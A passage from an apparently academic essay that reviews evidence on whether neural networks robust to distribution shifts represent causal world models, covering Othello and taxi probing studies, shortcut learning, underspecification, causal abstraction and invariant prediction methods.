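Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct location signal after every move, and the share of rides that succeeded despite hostile detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. This confirmed that the map contributes to the network's robustness, although most of the failures remained even with better localisation.

They also reconsidered the test that uses two routes to the same place. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed Vafa and colleagues' test. The networks failed later, during long and unusual continuations of the ride. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the benchmark for a similar reason, so that the rides did not require longer-range planning than the training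 data did.

This reversal supports the view in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) that behavioural tests are generally not much help in deciding whether a language model has a world model. Vafa and colleagues' results still correctly describe the network's behaviour, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the network contains an incoherent map.

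In the shortest-route network, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' 91 percent is an average over examples, so a probe could reach it by doing well at busy intersections. The network did represent the direction of its destination, and changing that representation changed where the taxi went. This representation was enough for ordinary rides but not for detours, and the network completed none of Beckmann and colleagues' detour rides.

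### Extrapolating from a few examples

A network could have an accurate map and still fail to use it for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this called an inductive bias probe. They train a network briefly on a few examples from a new task, then examine how it extrapolates to the rest. Despite its name, the probe does not read activations.

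Each task is to predict a value that depends only on the true state, such as a 0 or 1 assigned at random to each position on a line. If the network extrapolates from the state, it should make the same prediction for two sequences that end in the same state, and often different predictions for sequences that end in different states. Repeating the test over many tasks gives a score for each tendency.

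The best-known result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different ones, none of them correct. Three of the formulas did not include distance at all.

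The network had evidently not organised its predictions around Newton's law. But the force test is harder than it looks, because the force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, while its orbit barely depends on that mass. The training sequences therefore contain little information about the mass, and a network can predict orbits well without learning it, as in other cases where a distinction does not affect a system's score.

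The other tests avoid this problem because the sequence of moves fully determines the state. In the lattice test, an agent on a line of five positions can move left, move right or stay still. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time.

| Network and task | Treats the same state alike | Distinguishes different states |
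|---|---|---|
| Transformer, lattice | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, lattice | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no earlier training, Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On the lattice, the trained transformer's top prediction was always legal, but the transformer extrapolated only weakly from the agent's position. In Othello, learning to predict legal moves did not make the transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it became worse at telling different boards apart.

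Vafa and colleagues suggest that these networks group together states that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the full board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. All the networks they tested were also more likely to confuse two states that had the same legal moves.

Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar activation patterns. The network could still distinguish these intersections, and the grouping helped because the network could often produce a legal move even when it briefly got the taxi's location wrong. So a network can have both a bias towards legal moves and a detailed representation of the state.

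The inductive bias probe therefore does not test either claim in premise 2. It trains the network further, which changes the weights, so it measures how the network learns, and Vafa and colleagues present it that way. A low score suggests that the network does not tend to rely on the state when learning new tasks, but the original network may still have represented the state and used it. For a hospital that plans to adapt its system to new tasks, the score may be more useful than a probe of the system's activations. Among the networks that Vafa and colleagues tested on Othello, those with better scores also learned new tasks about the board better.

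### Matching a network to a causal graph

The edits described so far usually test one variable at a time. Causal abstraction tests whether a network matches a whole causal graph or algorithm, so it is the most direct way to study the network's mechanism. Geiger and colleagues intend it to guard against "just-so" stories, explanations unconnected to how the network works.

Researchers usually test for a match by swapping activations between two runs. Suppose they think the hospital network first estimates whether a patient is infected, then combines this with the patient's allergies to choose a drug. They run the network on Anna, who has an infection and no allergies, and on Ben, who has an allergy and no infection. They then copy the activations that supposedly stand for infection from Ben's run into Anna's run. If they are right, the network should now choose the treatment for someone with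 neither an infection nor an allergy. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output.

A network rarely represents a variable in its own separate group of neurons. Researchers therefore search for a transformation, called an alignment map, that gives each variable its own coordinates. A rotation was enough for Geiger and colleagues' network that compared pairs of objects, but the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the map can be.

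Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce identical activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
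- The network gives the correct outputs.

Most of these conditions are easy to satisfy, at least approximately. The map can then compute the algorithm instead of the network. Since the activations still distinguish every input, the map can in effect recover the inputs, calculate what the algorithm would output after a swap, and set the activations to values that make the network produce that output.

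Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on short stories in which one person, such as Kristi, gives something to another, such as Juana, and the model has to name the recipient. With a powerful nonlinear map, swaps produced the predicted output 100 percent of the time even in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With linear maps, accuracy rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

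The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms matched only about half the time, even with a nonlinear map. But Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples not used to fit the map, so the result for random networks did not come only from memorising the training examples.

This is another form of the problem of the observer with unlimited powers of calculation. If researchers can use any map, a network that performs its task will match the causal graph they have in mind and many others, so premise 2 will seem confirmed however the network performs the task. Limiting the maps to linear ones makes the test meaningful but assumes that networks store variables linearly. The successful edits to the Othello and taxi networks only added and subtracted patterns, which suggests that this assumption is often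 reasonable for small transformers. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it fails for some variables in other networks.

### Which combinations have appeared

The Othello and taxi networks can be compared on robustness to one type of shift, in which the tester repeatedly replaces the network's move with the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The tester replaces half the moves in Othello and, in the taxi test, three-quarters of the moves until the taxi has only just enough moves left to reach its destination.

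| Network | Success under forced moves | Structure found in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 97% | Accurate board, which the network uses |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | Less accurate board |
| Taxi, random walks, smaller network | 78% | Accurate map, which the network uses |
| Taxi, random walks, larger network | 63% | Accurate map, which the network uses |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0% | Direction of the destination, but little of the map |

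Robustness and represented structure mostly occur together in these networks, but the relationship is loose. Of the two taxi networks trained on random walks, the smaller one handles detours better although its map is no more accurate. Beckmann and colleagues found that the smaller network simply loses track of its location less often. They also followed one network through training and found that its performance under detours improved as its representation of individual intersections became more precise.

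Part of this association may come from the training data. Random games and random walks put a network in many situations that sensible play or driving would avoid. That could teach it to handle forced moves and also to represent its environment in more detail, even if neither caused the other. The experiment that strengthened the taxi's location signal is better evidence that the representation contributes to robustness, because it changed only the activations and robustness improved.

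Every robust network in this group had a represented model. This gives premise 2 some support, but there are only a few cases, and a robust network without such a model would be hard to recognise. Researchers can miss a representation by looking for the wrong variable, as happened with the first Othello probes.

There is less evidence of this kind for large language models. In Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fully determined the answer, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. That test measured only behaviour, and the taxi results show how misleading such a score can be about a network's internals. Beckmann and colleagues cite Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that language models sometimes learn a representation from their context but then fail to use it when a task requires it.

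The forced moves are also much milder than the interventions in Richens and Everitt's theorem. A detour takes the taxi to unusual places but doesn't change the streets. A test closer to the theorem would block some streets or reverse their direction, describe the change to the network, and check whether its routes adapt and whether the map in its activations changes to match.

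## Shortcut learning and what a passed test rules out

Premise 3 says feasible tests can show that a system is robust enough for premise 1 to apply. Researchers could inspect the Othello and taxi networks to check what produced their scores, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic system often has only the scores. A good score under a shift is weaker evidence the more easily a shortcut could have produced it. Shift tests measure what a system does, so they provide evidence about its policy and only indirect evidence about what the network represents.

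### What counts as a shortcut

A collapsed lung shows up on a chest X-ray, and so does the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) describes a set of X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. A network could score well on these images by detecting drains, but it would then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

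*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a precise definition. It splits the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and compares how well they predict the right answer y during training and after deployment:

P_train(y | c, s) ≠ P_train(y | c)

P_deploy(y | c, s) = P_deploy(y | c)

During training, the spurious part, s, carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but after deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning means that the system relies on s. The drain fits this definition of s if some X-rays are hard to read, because a drain then shows what a doctor has already concluded from other evidence.

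But the definition leaves out a common case. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape alone was enough to give the right answer, so location added no information, but the network learned to use location anyway and did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. The looser definition used so far, a cue that works in training and fails under some shift, covers both the drain and the location cue.

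The two cases have different causes. Using the drain improves the network's score on the training data, so training reinforces it. With the stars and moons, a network that used shape would have scored just as well, so the data favoured neither rule.

### Many models that fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

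β − 1/D

Suppose this rate is 0.3 per day. Two pairs of values, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10, fit the early data equally well but predict different effects from an intervention. If a lockdown halves β, growth falls to 0.05 per day with the first pair, so cases double every two weeks, while with the second pair it falls to 0.1 per day and cases double every week. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the fitted values depended on the arbitrary starting guess for D.

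Neural networks have far more adjustable values than this, and small random differences in training can decide which rule they learn. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting values of their final layer. On new examples of the kind they were trained on, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

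McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts. One such shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. It fails when the two nouns swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences like these, the networks scored from 0 to 66 percent, while guessing would score 50 percent.

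Even the best runs still relied on the shortcut. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "the student stopped the doctor", but none of the 100 networks got more than 4 percent of such cases right. A tester who chose the network that did best on swapped nouns would still have chosen one that failed on passive sentences.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on images with one type of damage hardly predicted its accuracy on images with another. They also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease.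 Two of these gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four camera types in the training data but behaved quite differently on images from a fifth type.

These results suggest that a hospital should test the exact network it plans to use. That network may fail a test that another network passed, even if the same developer trained both on the same data with the same procedure.

### Shortcuts in more recent studies

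Underspecification is still easy to produce. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every string in the training data was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy.

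The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as ")(". Most networks either mainly checked the nesting or mainly counted brackets. A smaller group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it would have given them only about 75 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, no test on familiar strings could have revealed it.

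The experiment also shows that a test can fail to rule out a different shortcut. Under the nesting rule, the right answer to every test string was "no", so a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would have scored 100 percent without checking the nesting.

The random seed may matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds become more alike late in training, while smaller ones never do. But the study compared next-word predictions, not behaviour under a shift. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, much larger image classifiers still varied far more on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

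It is also hard to predict which shortcuts a system will learn. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that could search the web or run code. When the factual questions in their training contained an irrelevant tag that looked related to searching, the agents learned to search whenever they saw it. Adding the tag to school maths problems raised the rate of unnecessary searches by 39 points. When the maths problems in training instead contained a tag related to code, adding that tag to factual questions barely changed how often the agents ran code. The data were equally unbalanced in both experiments, so a tester could not have worked out from the data which shortcut to look for.

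A pass also doesn't stay valid if training continues. According to *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image networks relied less on texture if texture was an unreliable cue early in their training. Further training on data full of shortcuts quickly removed the benefit. A hospital that updates its system on new records would therefore have to repeat the tests.

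### Reworded and renumbered problems

Testers often look for shortcuts in language models by changing the details of a problem. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turns a maths problem into a template, from which a program can generate variants with different names and numbers. A model that has memorised the answer will fail when the numbers change, but one that uses a correct method should still succeed. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) is extending the method to olympiad problems. In one selected example from the paper, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 percent after a rewording.

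The best current models do very well on most variants but still make occasional mistakes on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

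If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 in a row only about 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes tend to recur on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

At most part of the drop is evidence of shortcuts. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Only 8 percent came from the model falling back on a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with one crucial detail changed. The questions were also harder for models than typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some earlier model had answered wrongly. People answered the original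 questions correctly 91 percent of the time on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent they were.

The results matter more for premise 3 because the failures were unevenly distributed. In one set of four versions of a spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, where the models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108. They gave only 11 wrong answers out of 324 on the other three. A tester who had tried only those three would have concluded that nearly all the models were robust to changes in the question.

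### How much a pass should change belief

Suppose a tester is considering two explanations for a hospital system's success. Either its policy reflects the causes of the disease, or it relies on a shortcut. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a test:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | causes) / P(pass | shortcut)

Suppose that, before testing, a system's policy is equally likely to reflect the causes or to rely on a shortcut. Suppose also that a policy reflecting the causes would pass every test, while a shortcut has an independent 50 percent chance of working under each shift. A shortcut would then pass ten tests with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so ten passes would make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the policy reflects the causes.

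Now suppose the ten tests take place at ten hospitals with the same practice, so either all of them X-ray patients after inserting the drain or none do. The shortcut then works at all ten or at none. If the chance that it works at all ten is 50 percent, ten passes make the odds only 2 to 1 against the model using the shortcut. Testing at a hundred more hospitals with the same practice would not change these odds.

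Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose one shortcut in ten survives every shift of one kind, such as a move to a new hospital, while the rest have an independent 50 percent chance of surviving each shift. Ten passes give odds of about 9.9 to 1. Another 90 would raise them only to 10 to 1, because nearly all the remaining shortcuts are ones that such shifts never break. But if the ten passes were followed by one test of a different kind, which half of the remaining shortcuts would fail, passing it would double the odds to almost 20 to 1. Varied tests are therefore stronger evidence than many tests of the same kind.

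Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart very similar colours. The rats were actually smelling the paint. The experimenters could have repainted the maze in dozens of new colours without discovering this, as long as each paint had its own smell. Once they controlled for smell, the apparent skill disappeared.

The most informative shifts separate cues that normally occur together. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this idea to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If task A always came with one irrelevant visual cue in training and task B with another, the tester gives the instruction for A with the cue for B. A robot that follows the instruction does A, and one that uses the shortcut does B. The equivalent test for the X-ray system would use patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and patients with a drain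 and a healthy lung. The second group would also reveal a system that answers "yes" more often when unsure.

This requires the tester to think of the cue. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in interpreting sentences, was meant to be free of shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found more shortcuts than its designers had realised. Checking several different models also has limits. The models in Kelly and colleagues' study often failed on the same version of a question, and models that share a weakness may also share a shortcut that a test does not alter.

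Starting from even odds is also generous to the causal explanation in some cases. Li and colleagues' single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, so a tester who knew this should have started out much more sceptical of them than of deeper networks. If the initial odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a shortcut, ten independent passes leave odds of only about 10 to 1 in favour of causes.

A system with the right knowledge can make mistakes, so one failure is compatible with causal knowledge. Suppose such a system passes each test 95 percent of the time, while a shortcut passes half the time. Nine passes and one failure in ten independent tests still give odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the right knowledge. The failure does, however, count against low regret on that particular shift.

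High odds against a shortcut are not enough to establish premise 3, because Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under *every* intervention. If a system passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the whole family, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it would fail no more than about 0.3 percent of them. In the environment with 20 yes-or-no variables, the system could still fail on more than 3 billion combinations of interventions. An observer could probably still recover much of the causal model if the failures are few and unrelated, but may be unable to recover a variable's effects at all if the failures all involve that variable.

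The calculation also covers only two explanations. Passing the tests is not evidence against a lookup table with the right entries, or against a system that uses a non-causal cue that none of the shifts disturbs.

### Failing with the right information inside

A system can fail under a shift even if it has learned the relevant feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. A network has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In one version of the training data, every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water.

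When bird and background conflicted, the network's accuracy fell to 38.4 percent on the worst combination. But when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy was at least 94 percent for both types of bird. The network could therefore classify the birds by their own features when no background interfered. Its score for each answer was roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background, so a misleading background could outweigh the bird.

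Izmailov and colleagues then compared ordinary training with a method designed to improve accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Accuracy on that combination was 68.8 percent with ordinary training and 90.6 percent with the special method. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, using images in which all four combinations were equally common. The ordinary network rose to 91.1 percent, while the other stayed at about 90 percent. Most of the original 22-point gap therefore came from how the last layer weighted the information it received, since the earlier layers of both networks carried almost equally useful information about the birds.

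Both networks had trained on many ordinary photographs before Waterbirds, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. Even when the digit always predicted the answer in training, and the network got every image in the worst mismatched group wrong, a linear classifier could often tell from the network's activations what the harder picture showed. The exception was pictures of cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than the digits. In that case, the network failed under shift and its activations also held poor information about the harder picture.

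Retraining the last layer does not always fix the problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could raise accuracy for the worst-off group, but the networks remained susceptible to misleading cues.

Recent models that answer questions about images also fail to use information they encode. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" when shown a red traffic light. Its measurements suggest that such errors arise mostly because the models do not use the visual information, rather than because they never encoded it. As with the first Othello probes, a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a probe that reads only the average of a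 network's activations across an image can miss information present in the separate parts.

Unused information does not satisfy premise 2, but it matters in practice because a system that ignores the right feature may be much easier to repair than one that never learned it. A failed shift test shows only that the policy has high regret on that shift, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that almost never reported a collapsed lung, even when the patient had one. Linear probes of their activations scored between 0.72 and 0.75 at detecting the condition, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the models encoded something about it. But in the set of X-rays where most affected patients had a chest drain, the probes scored lower when the affected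 patients in the test were limited to those without one. The score for another model in the study fell from 0.79 to 0.60 because much of what its probe had detected was the drain rather than the collapsed lung.

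## Predictors that are robust without relying on causes

A cue that doesn't cause the outcome can still predict it reliably. The chest drain was an unreliable cue for X-ray networks because only treated patients had one, but infection causes fever in every hospital, so a diagnosis based on fever might stay accurate almost anywhere. A predictor might therefore stay accurate across the shifts found in practice without relying on causes.

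Researchers have studied this question with predictors that, unlike the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem, apply one fixed rule and receive no description of the shift. The evidence concerns which inputs affect the output, so it bears on the policy rather than on what a network represents.

### A predictor that relies on an effect

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the severity of a patient's infection, Y. It knows how much the patient was exposed to the bacteria, X₁, and has a temperature reading, X₂. In suitable units,

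Y = X₁ + N_Y

X₂ = Y + N₂

where N_Y and N₂ are independent noise with variances of 1 and 0.1. Exposure has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

The best estimate from exposure alone is X₁ itself, with an average squared error of 1. Temperature is a more precise guide, so the best estimate from both gives it ten times the weight:

Ŷ = (X₁ + 10X₂) / 11

The error falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. Subtracting the estimate from the true severity gives

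Y − Ŷ = (N_Y − 10N₂) / 11

Exposure has dropped out, so no change in exposure affects this predictor's accuracy, but noisier thermometers reduce it. If the noise in X₂ has variance s, the error is (1 + 100s)/121, which reaches 1 when s is 1.2, twelve times its training value. Below that variance, the predictor that uses an effect is more accurate than the one that uses only the cause.

A predictor could even omit the cause. The best estimate from temperature alone has an error of about 0.095, and average exposure would have to rise by about 20 standard deviations before the error reached 1. A hospital that tested this predictor on wards with very different levels of exposure would find it highly robust.

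### How stability can identify causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, found a more careful way to reason from stability to causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses data from several environments, such as different wards. It assumes that once we know all of the direct causes of Y, written X_S, the distribution of Y is the same in any two environments e and f:

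P_e(Y | X_S) = P_f(Y | X_S)

This holds if no environment changes the mechanism of Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its direct causes. The other variables can change in any way, and the researcher does not need to know which ones changed.

Sets of features that include non-causes can also be stable. The method therefore tests every set for stability and keeps only the features that appear in all the sets that pass. The causes themselves form one of the stable sets, so a feature that appears in every stable set must be a cause. With tests at the 5 percent level, the method has at most a 5 percent chance of selecting any feature that isn't a cause.

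In the infection example, suppose the data come from an ordinary ward and a ward with higher exposure. There are four sets to test:

- No features: fails, because infections are more severe on the second ward.
- Temperature alone: fails, because the same reading now goes with a slightly more severe infection.
- Exposure alone: passes.
- Exposure and temperature: passes.

Exposure is the only variable in both of the sets that pass, so the method correctly identifies it as the cause. But the predictor that also uses temperature is just as stable. We can identify the cause only because every set *without* exposure fails, which we couldn't discover by testing a single predictor.

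The choice of environments matters too. If the second ward differs only in its thermometers, severity has the same distribution on both wards, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues point out that intervening on an effect of Y can only rule it out as a cause. They prove that in linear models with normally distributed noise, a separate intervention on each feature is enough to find all the direct causes. For some graphs, one intervention on a well-placed cause is almost always enough.

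### Invariant risk minimization

With 20 features there are more than a million subsets to test, and an image has far too many pixels for such a search. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a network to extract features from the input so that the same final predictor, applied to those features, is the best one in every training environment. They hoped these features would capture the causes of the outcome.

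Wang and Veitch (2022) reported in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that neither IRM nor any of its rivals consistently beat ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. In one comparison from *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), IRM averaged 58.0 percent accuracy across art, clip art, product pictures and real-world images, while ordinary training averaged 60.6 percent.

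One reason is that training environments often differ in too few ways. If the hospital's wards differ only in exposure, the predictor that uses both exposure and temperature is best on every ward. IRM then does not penalize the use of temperature, and a later change of thermometers can still cause errors.

Hidden common causes are another problem. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) simulated an outcome with one effect, one cause and a hidden variable that influenced both the cause and the outcome. The correct causal weights were 0 for the effect and 1 for the cause. IRM gave the effect a weight of 0.75 and the cause a weight of −0.76, so it relied on the effect and got the direction of the cause's influence wrong. Ordinary training did slightly worse, with weights of 0.91 and −1.02.

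In some problems, predicting from causes is the wrong aim. Wang and Veitch define a broad class of shifts in which a stable part of the input exists, and prove that only three families of causal graph fit it. The best stable predictor is restricted to the direct causes of the outcome in only one of these families. They describe a network that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting and camera quality varied. The photograph is an effect of the disease, so a predictor restricted to the disease's causes would have to ignore it.

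### Causal features on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran the largest test of causal predictors in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural distribution shift. For example, they trained income models on most regions of the United States and tested them in New England, and they tested unemployment models on people without a high school diploma.

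They sorted the features of each task using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they classed 4 of 25 features as clearly causal, including education and past smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included features such as obesity and diet, which diabetes may also influence. Six features were probably effects of diabetes, including high blood pressure and heart disease. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different groups of features.

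Models with all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the original setting and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the clearly causal features came last. The higher accuracy of the models with all the features did not come with a larger drop after the shift. Their accuracy dropped significantly less than the causal models' on 7 tasks. The causal models had the smaller drop on only one task, where they did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

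Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new setting on all five tasks that included such effects. However, models using only these effects predicted no better than a constant guess in the original setting, and on two tasks they did extremely badly after the shift.

Methods designed to find causes did not change the result. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and similar methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes for only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

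They suggest that a predictor can be robust without relying on causes if the new setting contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features still have the same chance of the outcome. The best predictor in the old setting is then also the best in the new one, whether or not its features are causes.

### Objections to the comparison

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many of the other features had almost perfectly stable ones. Since a true causal mechanism should not change between settings, they argue that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified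 some features or left out hidden common causes.

Nastl and Hardt had already tested for the first possibility by repeating the comparison with each causal feature removed in turn, and with 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set. The exceptions were all in a task that predicted whether students would answer a question correctly, where removing the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause, improved accuracy. These checks make it unlikely that one or two mistakes explain the result, but 500 sets are a tiny share of the 33 million possible with 25 features. The checks also cannot rule out hidden common causes.

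The shifts may also have been too mild for causal features to show their advantage. In simulations by Machlanski and colleagues, the causal predictor won when the relationship between the non-causal features and the outcome reversed after training, and lost when it did not. This shows that a large enough shift can favour causal predictors, but not how often such shifts occur. Nastl and Hardt point to two real problems where earlier research suggests that causal methods would help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

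The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory that predicting from causes gives the best protection against arbitrarily large interventions on the features, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. Even if Machlanski and colleagues are right about why the causal models did worse, predictors using stable non-causes were still the most accurate after these shifts. Good performance across shifts of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a predictor relies on causes.

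### When a few new cases are available

A hospital adopting a system can usually check it on some of its own patients. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, asked when causal knowledge helps in this situation. Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount t, while the mechanism behind the other symptom stays the same. Predictors trained on the old population then have these errors:

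- Both causes: 1
- Both causes and the stable symptom: 1/2
- All four features: 1/3 + t²/9

Using all the variables is best for shifts below about 1.2, and using the causes plus the stable symptom is best for larger shifts. The causes alone are never best. A predictor can therefore use the stable symptom, which is an effect, and still be protected against unlimited shifts in the other symptom.

A true cause can also predict poorly on its own. If an outcome has two causes and the training data come from two populations that differ only in one of them, invariant causal prediction finds that cause and misses the other. The error of a predictor that uses only the first cause then grows without limit as the missing cause shifts. IRM does no better in this example, because it learns the same predictor as ordinary training, which uses all four features.

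Labelled cases from the new population can show which predictor to use. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with plenty of training data, the number of cases needed to benefit from the better of two candidates is roughly proportional to

1/Δ

where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new population. There is also a minimum number, which grows with the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ cases, no method can reliably get the benefit. If t is 3, the all-feature predictor is worse than the one with the stable symptom by about 0.83. If t is 1.5, the difference is only 0.083, so telling them apart takes about ten times as many cases. A few patients from a mildly different hospital will therefore rarely reveal that a predictor depends on an unstable symptom.

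### Why premise 1 survives

These findings are consistent with premise 1, that low regret implies a causal model. The predictors in these studies stayed fairly accurate under a few shifts, while the theorem requires near-optimal choices under every local intervention, including interventions on effects and on the outcome itself.

The infection example shows the difference. The table gives the average squared error of each fixed predictor and of the best predictor available to someone who knows what has changed.

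| Environment | Exposure only | Temperature only | Both | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ward | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Exposure raised by 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
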